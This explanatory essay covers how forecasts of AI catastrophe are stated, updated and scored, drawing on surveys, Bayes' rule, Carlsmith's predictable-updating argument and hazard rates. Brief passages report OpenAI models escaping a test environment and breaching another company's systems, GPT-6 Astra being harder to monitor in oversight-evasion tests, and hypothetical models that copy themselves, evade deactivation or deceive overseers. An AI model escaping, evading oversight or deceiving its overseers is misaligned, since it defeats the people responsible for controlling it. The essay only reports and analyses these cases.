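# How forecasts of AI risk are kept current

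## What is an AI risk forecast, and how does it go out of date?

An AI risk forecast is the probability that a person or group assigns to a particular harm from artificial intelligence within a given period. The harm may be anything from an accident that kills fifty people to human extinction. Researchers and company executives give personal estimates in interviews and posts, often called P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Survey teams collect estimates from thousands of AI researchers. Forecasting tournaments put the same questions to subject experts and to superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in past tournaments.

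A forecast of AI catastrophe is a credence, the probability that a particular person gives to a claim at a particular time. It can't be calculated from past cases, because there are none. People often keep quoting the figure long after they have stopped giving its date.

### The parts of a usable forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed early in his work on prediction that many experts were vague and that few people held them to account. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the invented example of a warning that the economy of Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis. The warning doesn't specify what counts as a crisis or when "soon" ends. "My P(doom) is 10%" is hardly better, though the number makes it look more exact. Doom could mean that everyone dies, or that people live on with no control over their future. The period could be ten years or a thousand. The speaker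 may or may not be assuming that somebody builds AI smarter than humans.

A usable forecast has five parts: the event, the period, the conditions, the probability, and the date the forecaster made it. One forecast with all five comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the ninth wave of a repeated survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The event is a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, and the period runs to 2100. The condition is rapid progress by 2030, meaning AI that can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave a probability of 10%, and the institute gathered the answers between 19 May and 10 June 2026.

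The probability changes with the assumed rate of AI progress, the deadline and the event being forecast. The median expert's 10% falls to 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. If progress is rapid, it falls to 5% with a deadline of 2050 and 1% with a deadline of 2030. If the event is fifty deaths or $100 billion in damage, the same experts give 62% by 2050.

"Catastrophic" can describe harms of very different sizes. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. The University of Queensland (2026) gives the threshold as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The result sounds far worse than LEAP's partly because a million deaths is roughly one eight-hundredth of the toll in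 LEAP's question. The experts were also assuming that nobody acts to reduce the risks; with pragmatic countermeasures, the count falls to 5.

Exact wording can also exclude events that a casual reader would count. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Those models had already been released, so the order did not count.

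Individuals' public statements tend to leave out one or two parts of a forecast. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. His statement has an event, time period, probability and date but no conditions, so readers can't tell, for instance, whether he was assuming that the companies keep racing. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems". That statement has no time period, and it's unclear whether the 50% accounts for the possibility that nobody develops such systems. Irving has separately given 50% on the condition that superintelligence is created,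 which is a different and less alarming claim.

### When AI arrives, and what happens then

People use "AI forecast" to mean three different things. A timeline forecast is a prediction of when an AI capability will arrive, and doesn't cover harm. A conditional risk is the probability of harm given that advanced AI exists. A risk estimate is the probability of a stated harm within a stated period, accounting for the chance that advanced AI never arrives.

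The first two multiply to give the third. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to advanced AI by some date, and 10% to a catastrophe by that date if advanced AI arrives. The risk estimate is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, or 6%. Strictly there is a second term to add, for catastrophes that happen without advanced AI:

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe, given advanced AI) + P(no advanced AI) × P(catastrophe, given no advanced AI)

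If only advanced AI could cause the event in question, the second term is zero and 6% stands.

Another forecaster could reach 6% from a 10% chance of advanced AI and a 60% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. The two forecasters agree on the overall risk but not on its components, so the same news can change their estimates by different amounts. If both raise their chance of advanced AI by ten percentage points, the first forecaster's risk estimate rises to 7% and the second's to 12%.

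The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some sceptical of AI risk and some concerned about it, to work through their disagreement. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the sceptics gave 0.1% and the concerned group 25%. Dividing each group's chance of catastrophe by its chance of powerful AI gives a conditional risk of about 0.1% for the sceptics and 28% for the concerned group, so they disagree almost entirely about what happens once powerful AI exists. Part of that disagreement is about speed, because over the next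 thousand years, and for a somewhat broader set of bad outcomes, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%.

A forecaster can give a specific estimate of when human-level AI will arrive and still be very unsure how dangerous it will be. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and TIME reported in 2023 that he had not changed his mind. When asked in the same 2011 interview about the chance of extinction, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the first year or so after human-level AI, and said that nobody had a good estimate.

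Some forecasters try to improve their estimates by splitting the conditional part into smaller pieces. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. About a year after his first draft, he raised the estimate to more than 10%.

### Moving a number, and scoring it

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a credence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

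new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe by some date. She thinks a model would fail a certain safety test with probability 60% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. If the model fails, the likelihood ratio is 60% over 20%, or 3, so her odds go from 1:9 to 3:9 and her credence rises to 3/12, or 25%. If it passes, the ratio is 40% over 80%, or one half, so her odds become 1:18 and her credence falls to about 5%.

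The same likelihood ratio of 3 would raise a credence of 0.1% only to 0.3%, so a small change in percentage points can be a large response to evidence. For example, Karger's sceptics said their credence would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. That rise is less than one percentage point, but it implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. They put the chance of such a finding at only about 1%.

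The Brier score measures how far off a forecast was once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. These scores run from 0 to 1, but another version adds the squared errors for "happened" and "did not happen", which doubles every score, so anyone comparing scores from two studies has to check which version each one uses. A single score means little because it may reflect luck, so telling good forecasters from bad ones requires averaging scores over many questions.

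### How an estimate ages

A recorded estimate can go out of date in five ways: less of the forecast period is left, new evidence arrives, the forecaster changes method, someone rewords the question or alters its conditions, or, for a group estimate, different people answer.

The last three can change a published figure substantially even if nobody changes their mind. In the 2023 round of a large survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the mean answer to a question about human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 14.4% and the median was 5%, so reporting the mean instead of the median would nearly triple the headline figure. The group had also recruited from twice as many conferences as in 2022, and it gave some participants a new version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years.

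The wording of a question can greatly change the forecast. In a public survey connected with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered people's extinction estimates by six orders of magnitude. In the discussion under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, though nobody in that discussion could say by how much. Forecasts also vary with who answers. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the tournament itself. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the AI experts put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%.

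AI forecasts go out of date quickly because AI changes quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047. Forecasts with short deadlines also go out of date quickly. LEAP's panel had predicted the length of the tasks that the best AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes with more than seven months of the year left, which was already within the range of the median predictions.

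Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared a survey's one-year forecasts with what happened in 2025 and found the median forecast mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of the same respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, but nobody can score those forecasts yet. Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions was to define the event, set a deadline and wait, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is the death of everyone.

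Forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 are hard to compare using Brier scores. If the extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. If it doesn't, the experts' 3% forecast will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% will score 0.00001, a difference of less than a thousandth of a point, even though the experts' estimate was about eight times as high.

Forecasters have looked for earlier evidence about long-range risks. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare its participants' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050, to learn whether people who forecast well at short range also do so at long range. Harford points to a newer project in which AI systems forecast smaller AI disasters as well as huge ones, because the smaller losses can be observed and may help in estimating the larger ones. So far the near-term signals look weak. When the Forecasting Research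 Institute searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring its sceptical and concerned groups closer together, the best one it found would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between them by an average of 1.2 points.

With so little feedback, old figures stay in use. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years at 1 in 10, and the chance of one from all causes together at 1 in 6. When The Generalist introduced a podcast with Ord in 2025, it gave the odds for "this century" as roughly one in six, without indicating that the number came from a text he had finished in 2019.

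Ord has reviewed his estimates since then without replacing them. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he observed that the leading AI systems were no longer the game-playing agents he had worried about in the book, so its main threat scenario did not directly apply to them. He thought the race between companies had made matters worse and new government interest had made them better, and he called the overall picture "mixed". He offered no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had changed by that much. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes the same caution from *The Precipice* itself, that the figures show only an order of magnitude. An estimate of 1 in 10 could therefore mean anything from about 3% to about 30%.

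In the book, Ord started from an even chance that AI would outperform humans at almost every task within the century, so his total risk of 1 in 10 implies a conditional risk of about 1 in 5. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 his median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred. If that interval leaves a tenth of the probability on either side, the chance within a century is a little under 90%. If the conditional risk is still 1 in 5, the total risk is nearly 18%. Ord did not do this calculation, "transformative" is a different threshold from the book's, and his view of the conditional risk may also have changed. Even so, 18% would still round to 1 in 10 to the nearest power of ten.

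## Should a forecaster be able to predict their own revisions?

A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year seems to have a reason to raise it now. The precise version of this idea is the martingale property, a rule in probability theory that today's credence equals the average of the credences one might hold later, each weighted by its probability. Someone who gives 10% today but expects to give 15% on average next year is already being inconsistent.

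The rule follows in two lines from the law of total probability. Let H be a claim, such as "AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100", and let E be a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(H, given E) × P(E) + P(H, given not E) × P(not E)

The left-hand side is the forecaster's credence today. If she follows Bayes' rule, P(H, given E) on the right of the second line is her credence after seeing E, and P(H, given not E) is her credence if E does not appear. Each is multiplied by the probability of that outcome, so the right-hand side is her average later credence. A glossary entry titled *conservation of expected evidence* lists the rule's other names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

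The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, illustrated the rule with a complaint from 1631. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, noticed that accusers treated both fear and calm in prison as proof of a woman's guilt. The two lines above rule this out, because if E raises a credence, the absence of E has to lower it. A forecaster who would raise her risk estimate when a model fails a safety test must therefore lower it when the model passes, though perhaps by much less.

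### Why the likelier direction can be known

A good forecaster can know which way the next revision will probably go, though people often take the rule to mean that she can't. In the safety test worked through earlier, the forecaster's 10% would rise to 25% if the model failed and fall to about 5.3% if it passed. On her figures, the chance of a failure is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 24%, so her forecast will probably fall. Her average later credence is still 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3% = 10%, as the rule requires.

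Before the test, she can be 76% sure that her estimate is about to fall. She still has no reason to lower it in advance, because a rise, though less likely, would be about three times as large. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith gives the more extreme case of a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. The reader's confidence will almost certainly rise by one percentage point, but it has a 1% chance of falling by 99.

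Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that this kind of skew is normal in forecasts. His example is the 2022 French presidential election. That January, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning. Someone who agreed and later learned the result would move to 100% with probability 60% and to 0% with probability 40%. The overall change is therefore more likely to be up than down, and Lewis argues that the same is usually true of each small step. Good news for Macron might move the forecast from 60% to 63%, while bad news, being more of a surprise, might move it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, good news has to be twice as likely as bad, so such a forecast typically climbs slowly and occasionally drops sharply.

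The drift is stronger the further the credence is from 50%. Suppose a poll points to the eventual winner 70% of the time, whoever that is. For a 60% favourite, the chance that the poll is favourable is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. For a 90% favourite, it is 66%. Lewis expects a symmetric random walk, with up and down equally likely, only in special cases, such as when a forecaster is close to 50%. Deadlines add another drift, because forecasts that something will happen by a given date tend to fall as time runs out.

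The rule applies to the mean, but people who forecast timelines usually publish the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that advanced AI arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2060. Her median is 2030 and her mean is 2042. If she is about to learn which year is right, her median will either stay at 2030 or jump to 2060, so she should expect it to move twelve years later on average. The expected change in her mean is zero. A predictable shift in a median arrival date is therefore a weaker reason to criticize a forecaster than a predictable shift, on average, in a risk estimate.

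### Is a steady trend a sign of slow thinking?

Yudkowsky has taken a harsher view of steady trends in forecasts. In a Facebook post that Lewis quotes, he wrote that slightly better reasoners spend their lives watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" toward views they themselves reached six years earlier, after which their own beliefs follow a random walk. He wondered whether Metaculus would produce saner forecasts if it forecast what its own forecast would be in three years.

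This doesn't hold as a general claim about good reasoning. As his own *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, a high chance of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other. A narrower complaint, that Metaculus users should have expected the AI advances that kept moving their forecasts, is more plausible. But the shape of the line on the chart can't show whether they should have, because that depends on the particular forecasts and what the forecasters knew.

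A long run of revisions in one direction is some evidence that a forecaster updates too slowly. Slow updating is a common fault, and it produces such runs more often than good forecasting does. Suppose a run like this is twice as likely from a slow forecaster as from a good one, and an observer starts out 20% sure that a particular forecaster is slow. Seeing the run moves the odds from 1:4 to 2:4, so the observer ends at 33%. That would justify a closer look at the forecaster's record, but good forecasting would still be the more likely explanation.

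*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* discusses how a pooled forecast can also move slowly when no individual is slow. Suppose twenty people have put an event at 40%, and then news makes 10% the right answer. If the twenty don't come back to update and two newcomers a day enter 10%, a plain average will take ten days to reach 25%, even though everyone who looked at the news got it right at once. Metaculus uses a somewhat better formula than a plain average, but it apparently doesn't avoid the problem entirely.

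Lewis would look for slow updating in a long record of resolved questions. Events given an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time, whether the 80% was a first forecast or a tenth. If a forecaster's first estimates are well calibrated but later ones are increasingly too timid, the forecaster is probably reacting too slowly. Statisticians have also devised tests based on how much forecasts move. All these tests require many questions, and no questions about AI catastrophe have been resolved.

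Being ahead of the crowd doesn't prove much either. Lewis imagines ten events that a well-calibrated crowd puts at 90% each, and a bolder forecaster who says 99% every time. Nine of the events happen, and on those nine the crowd moves towards the bold forecaster, who can claim to have seen it coming. The tenth doesn't happen, which leaves the bold forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.098 (on the 0-to-1 scale), slightly worse than the crowd's 0.090. Anyone who has seen a few AI forecasts move towards their own view is in the bold forecaster's position before the tenth event.

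### Carlsmith's scary model

Carlsmith wrote his essay because he had noticed that when a company releases a new AI model, some people who try it, himself included, become much more worried about AI catastrophe. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected a model about that good, their estimates should already have reflected most of that worry.

His worked example concerned GPT-6, which was then a hypothetical future model. A forecaster is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", whatever that means to her. If it is, her probability of doom will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Her probability today should be:

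0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

A forecaster whose current estimate is 42% might have an 80% chance of revising it to 50% and a 20% chance of revising it to 10%. She can predict that it will probably rise, but the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 42%.

Now suppose someone asks for her estimate and she answers without really picturing the model. She says 20% if GPT-6 is scary-smart and keeps 10% if it isn't, which gives 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 10% = 18%. When the scary-smart model comes out, her estimate rises to 50% anyway. She was wrong about how she would judge the model, even though she had thought it 80% likely.

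Carlsmith shows with a bet that this is a real inconsistency. The forecaster agrees in advance that if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. At 20% she values the ticket at $20, so the price looks good. Once the model is out she values it at $50 and has to part with it for $30. (Collecting on the ticket would be difficult, as he admits.)

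OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence. People who recorded in 2023 what they would think if such a model appeared can now compare that with what they think today. Someone who said 18% then and says 50% now purely because Astra is so capable has made the mistake in the example. But OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and in July the company's models had escaped from a test environment and breached another company's systems. A forecaster who hadn't expected those things could properly arrive at a different probability from the one the 2023 calculation gave.

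Carlsmith drew the example from his own experience. The 5% in his report came from multiplying 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%. The first 65% was the chance that by 2070 people would be able to build, at a feasible cost, systems that can plan, understand how power works, and beat the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking and persuasion. Dividing 5% by 65% gives about 8%, so he was in effect predicting that if such systems arrived, he would look at them and feel 92% sure that things would be all right. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

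If the 65% stayed the same when he raised the total to more than 10%, the risk given those systems rose from 8% to over 15%. He evidently made this kind of error even though the report had warned about it. The report said that people who multiply a chain of conditional probabilities may not properly imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so may treat the premises as less connected than they are.

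### How far a credence can be expected to grow

The martingale property also limits how likely a large rise can be. A credence has at most a 1/k chance of ever growing k-fold, so it has at most a 50% chance of ever doubling and at most a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold.

If a forecaster's credence is p today and its expected later change is always zero, the chance q that it ever reaches k × p is at most 1/k. If she stops revising as soon as it gets there, her average final credence is still p, because the changes she skips average zero. With probability q she finishes at k × p or above, and otherwise she finishes at zero or above, so her average is at least q × k × p. Since that average is p, q can't exceed 1/k. The general result is Ville's inequality, published by Jean Ville in 1939. It holds for any martingale that can't go below zero, including a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

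The bound is strict for someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.1%. She must think there is at most a 10% chance that she will ever reach 1%, at most a 1% chance that she will ever reach 10%, and at most a 0.2% chance that she will ever reach 50%. The same bound applies to a forecaster at 99.9%, because his credence in survival is 0.1%. He can give at most a 10% chance to ever falling to 99%, and at most a 0.2% chance to ever falling to 50%. Carlsmith asks people at both extremes whether they are really that sure about their own future opinions.

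The limit applies only to increases. A credence of 10% can have a 60% chance of falling to 5% if it has a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%, since 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 17.5% = 10%.

A related limit is more useful when the evidence is a particular event. After seeing evidence E, a forecaster's credence can be at most their earlier credence, p, divided by the probability they gave E beforehand. Someone who put doom at 0.1% in 2023, and thought GPT-6 would more likely than not be as capable as it is, can't go above 0.2% because of that capability. Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for people who stay below 0.1% until the case for AI risk wins conventional academic approval, such as a paper in *Nature*. If they think there is a 10% chance of that happening, and would then go above 1%, that possibility alone adds more than 0.1% to what their credence should be now, so their present number is too low.

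His most extreme case is an estimate of about one in five million by David Thorstad, a philosopher. Someone with that estimate should give at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that it will ever rise to 1%. Thorstad has since called the figure too generous. He also doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense, which matters more here because the bound is a problem only for someone who means the number as a considered credence.

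A low estimate can pass the test, as that of Karger's sceptics does, though passing doesn't show that the estimate is right. The sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and gave about a 1% chance to the evaluators' finding that would raise their estimate to 1%. That possibility contributes 0.01 × 1%, or 0.01 percentage points, to their current 0.1%. If the finding never comes, their estimate should gradually fall to about 0.09%.

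Carlsmith's own revision is harder to judge. Given his 2021 estimate, he should have thought there was less than a 50% chance that he would ever more than double it, yet he did so within about a year. An event with a probability of up to 50% isn't very surprising, so the doubling alone is weak evidence that he made a mistake. The implied 8% is better evidence, since he rejected it on reflection, without any new information.

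Carlsmith's moods are more of a problem for the theory. He wrote in a footnote to his report that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. Under the bound, a rise from 1% to 10% has a chance of at most 1 in 10. The fall back to 1% raises his credence in survival from 90% to 99%, which has a chance of at most 10 in 11. A full cycle therefore has a chance of at most 1 in 11, and two in a row at most 1 in 121. Someone who regularly repeats this cycle can't be responding to evidence alone. Katja Grace, an AI researcher whose suggestions appear throughout the 2023 essay, offered a kinder explanation: a person can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once, and which part they think of varies from day to day. If so, an average over several days would be a better estimate than any single day's.

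### When a low estimate should rise first

If evidence usually points towards the truth, a person who thinks catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried. Carlsmith first applies this to AI sceptics, and says it would be a red flag if they grew steadily more worried. He then describes an exception, using an example from Grace.

A passenger on a boat heading down a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, and she can't tell its size until she gets there. Her chance of dying is therefore 0.80 × 10% = 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign at the one-mile point will say so. She has a 20% chance of seeing the sign, which would lower her estimate to zero, and an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise it to 10%. The average, weighted by probability, is still 8%. So she should think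 her estimate will probably rise at the one-mile point, even though she also thinks she will probably survive. The most likely path, with a probability of 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%, is that her estimate rises from 8% to 10% and then falls to zero when the waterfall turns out to be small.

Many views about AI have this structure. The waterfall is the arrival of advanced AI, its size is how dangerous the technology turns out to be, and the sign would be something like a long stall in AI progress. A forecaster who thinks advanced AI is likely, but that catastrophe is unlikely even if it arrives, should expect her risk estimate to rise gradually as time passes without a stall.

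As advanced AI arrives, a forecaster's risk estimate can creep up only so far, and the limit depends on how likely she thought the arrival was. Take the two forecasters introduced earlier, who reached the same 6% risk by different routes. The one who gave advanced AI a 60% chance should expect a 60% chance of her estimate rising to 10%. The one who gave it only 10% should expect a 90% chance of her estimate falling to zero, and a 10% chance of it rising tenfold. For Carlsmith in 2021, the arrival of the relevant systems would have explained a rise from 5% to about 8%, but not to 50%. For someone already 90% sure of advanced AI, its arrival explains almost no increase.

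The example also depends on the passenger hearing nothing of the waterfall until she reaches it. Carlsmith thinks some AI dangers may be like that, with no sign of trouble until shortly before it arrives, but he expects clues about others. Researchers may catch models deceiving their overseers, or may learn to read what goes on inside them. If such clues can arrive, a person who thinks advanced AI is probably safe should expect reassuring ones. These would lower the person's estimate of the risk, while the approach of advanced AI would raise it. Which effect comes first depends on the details of the person's view.

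The same reasoning constrains people who are very worried about AI risk. Carlsmith overheard one of them say in 2018 that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort. Spee's witch-hunters reasoned similarly. Someone who counts an alarming experimental result as support for their view must become slightly less confident when such experiments find nothing alarming.

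### Should a more frightened later self be trusted?

The derivation assumes that the later credence comes from applying Bayes' rule to new evidence, but the credence of a person sitting in front of an alarming machine may change for other reasons. Carlsmith raises this objection himself with the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once she is on the plane. She shouldn't raise her estimate today on that account, because she will have learned nothing new about crashes by boarding.

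When his views on AI change, Carlsmith tends to side with his later self, who has more data. He also thinks that words like "superintelligence" are hard to grasp fully from a distance, and compares this to the difference between a journalist who has the right casualty figures and a soldier who knows what a casualty is. If he meets advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he insists that he should take that seriously too. Familiarity could mislead him in that case, since people get used to new technology quickly and a machine may seem harmless merely because it appears in an ordinary setting.

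The argument from more data has some merit, but fear and data arrive together and are hard to separate. This is harder still in Carlsmith's case because, as he acknowledges in his report, the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways he couldn't fully correct, and some of his later worry may have come from these people.

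A forecaster can partly trust her future reaction. In the GPT-6 example, suppose she expects to feel 50% on meeting a scary-smart model, her detached judgement for the same case is 20%, and she thinks half of the difference would be panic. She should then use 35% for that case, which makes her estimate today 0.80 × 35% + 0.20 × 10% = 30%, between the 18% and the 42%. The discount is a guess, but to use it she has to state how much she distrusts herself and apply the same doubt to feelings of relief.

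In November 2025 Carlsmith announced that he was joining the AI company Anthropic, and he discussed the worry that colleagues and a salary would make him less concerned about AI risk than he should be. He planned to keep in touch with people who held other views and to arrange his finances so that he could leave. But he declined to promise that his views would not move closer to those of his new colleagues as he learned more, because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions. By then he gave a "double-digit" probability to AI destroying humanity's future, with no date attached, so the figure isn't directly comparable with his 5% by 2070. He reported that working out the most promising safety plan he could find had made him more pessimistic, and a change that follows months of study deserves more trust than a sudden reaction to first using a new model.

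Forecasters can also take consistency too far. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next US president will be a potato, and who says one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40. By the 1/k bound, this ten-billion-fold rise had at most a one in ten billion chance of happening. The sensible conclusion is that the first number was never a considered estimate that took possible revisions into account. Someone who once put AI doom at one in five million, and who now finds that the evidence supports 20%, may feel obliged to settle on a lower number to stay consistent with the old one. Carlsmith advises them to say "oops" and go to 20%.

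## What does the passage of time alone do to an estimate?

A forecaster who answers a fixed-date question, such as the probability of AI catastrophe "by 2100", has to lower her estimate as the deadline gets closer, even if nothing happens and she is as worried as before. She may never need to change her estimate for a rolling-window question, such as the probability of catastrophe in "the next ten years", because its deadline moves forward with the calendar.

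The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in the next short period, given that it hasn't happened yet. If it is the same every year, at h, then:

risk over n years = 1 − (1 − h)^n

Suppose the hazard of an AI catastrophe stays at 0.5% a year. In 2026, with 74 years left, the risk by 2100 is 31%. After ten years without a catastrophe, 64 years are left and the risk by 2100 is 27%. The risk over the next ten years is 4.9% on both dates. In 2090 the next ten years end in 2100, so both risks are 4.9%.

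The fall from 31% to 27% is consistent with the martingale property, because the forecaster also allowed a 4.9% chance that a catastrophe would raise her estimate to 100% within those ten years. If she still says 31% in 2036, she has in effect become more worried, because a 31% risk over the remaining 64 years implies a higher hazard of 0.58% a year.

Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that a constant hazard is "memoryless", meaning that the time already elapsed has no bearing on the time remaining. A radioactive atom that has lasted a thousand years is as likely to decay in the next year as a new one. But nobody knows the hazard from AI as well as physicists know an isotope's decay rate, so a forecaster can take a decade without a catastrophe as some evidence that the hazard is lower than they thought.

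### How much a quiet decade reveals

Suppose a forecaster thinks the annual risk of an event is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. The probability of ten years without the event is 0.98^10, or 82%, at the higher rate and 0.999^10, or 99%, at the lower. The likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.99, about 0.83, so after ten such years her credence in the higher rate falls from 50% to only 45%. It would take about 114 years in total without the event to bring it down to 10%.

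Her rolling-window estimate of the risk over the next ten years now falls too, from 9.6% to 8.8%, because she has become slightly more confident in the lower rate. Her estimate of the risk by 2100 falls from 42% to 36%, with about half of that drop coming from the shorter window and half from what she has learned.

This kind of learning can make something look more durable as it ages even though it isn't becoming more durable. Ord gives the example of a radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life. Each year without a decay is evidence against the higher decay rates, so an observer expects the isotope to last longer and longer, though its actual decay rate doesn't change. He shows that the effect also occurs when the true hazard rises as a power of time, provided the observer is unsure of its scale and thinks the scale could be arbitrarily close to zero. The effect disappears if the hazard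 rises exponentially.

Some forecasters estimate the chance of an event solely from the years that have passed without one, using a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for repeated trials. After n trials without an event, the rule puts the chance of one on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, show that when there are no natural trials, the result depends on the length of time counted as one trial. In their example, two seismologists have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake and want the chance of another decade without one. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. The paper's replacement rule puts the chance of an event in the next t years, after T years without one, at t/(T + t), regardless of the unit of time.

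Even the repaired rule depends heavily on the starting date. If we count from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the usual date for the beginning of AI research, 70 years have passed without an AI catastrophe, and the chance of one in the next ten is 10/80, or 12.5%. If we count from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the chance is 10/14, or 71%, but that figure comes almost entirely from the rule's built-in assumptions. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule does badly when, as here, the period without a catastrophe is short and there is prior reason to expect a long wait.

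### Quiet years before the danger exists

Ten years without a catastrophe are evidence about the risk from dangerous AI only if dangerous AI existed during that time. If no AI system in those years could have caused the catastrophe, it would not have happened whether dangerous AI carries a risk of 2% a year or 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and a forecaster who started with even odds on the two rates keeps them. If dangerous systems existed for only the last two of the ten years, her credence in the 2% rate falls from 50% to 49%.

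When a forecaster expects no risk in the next few years, the passing of those years doesn't lower her estimate of the risk by a fixed date. Suppose she is sure that AI will be harmless until 2036 and will then bring a hazard of 0.5% a year. Her estimate of the risk by 2100 is 27% in 2026 and still 27% in 2036, while her estimate for the next ten years rises from zero to 4.9%. A fully expected rise in the hazard can therefore raise a rolling-window estimate but not, by itself, a fixed-date one.

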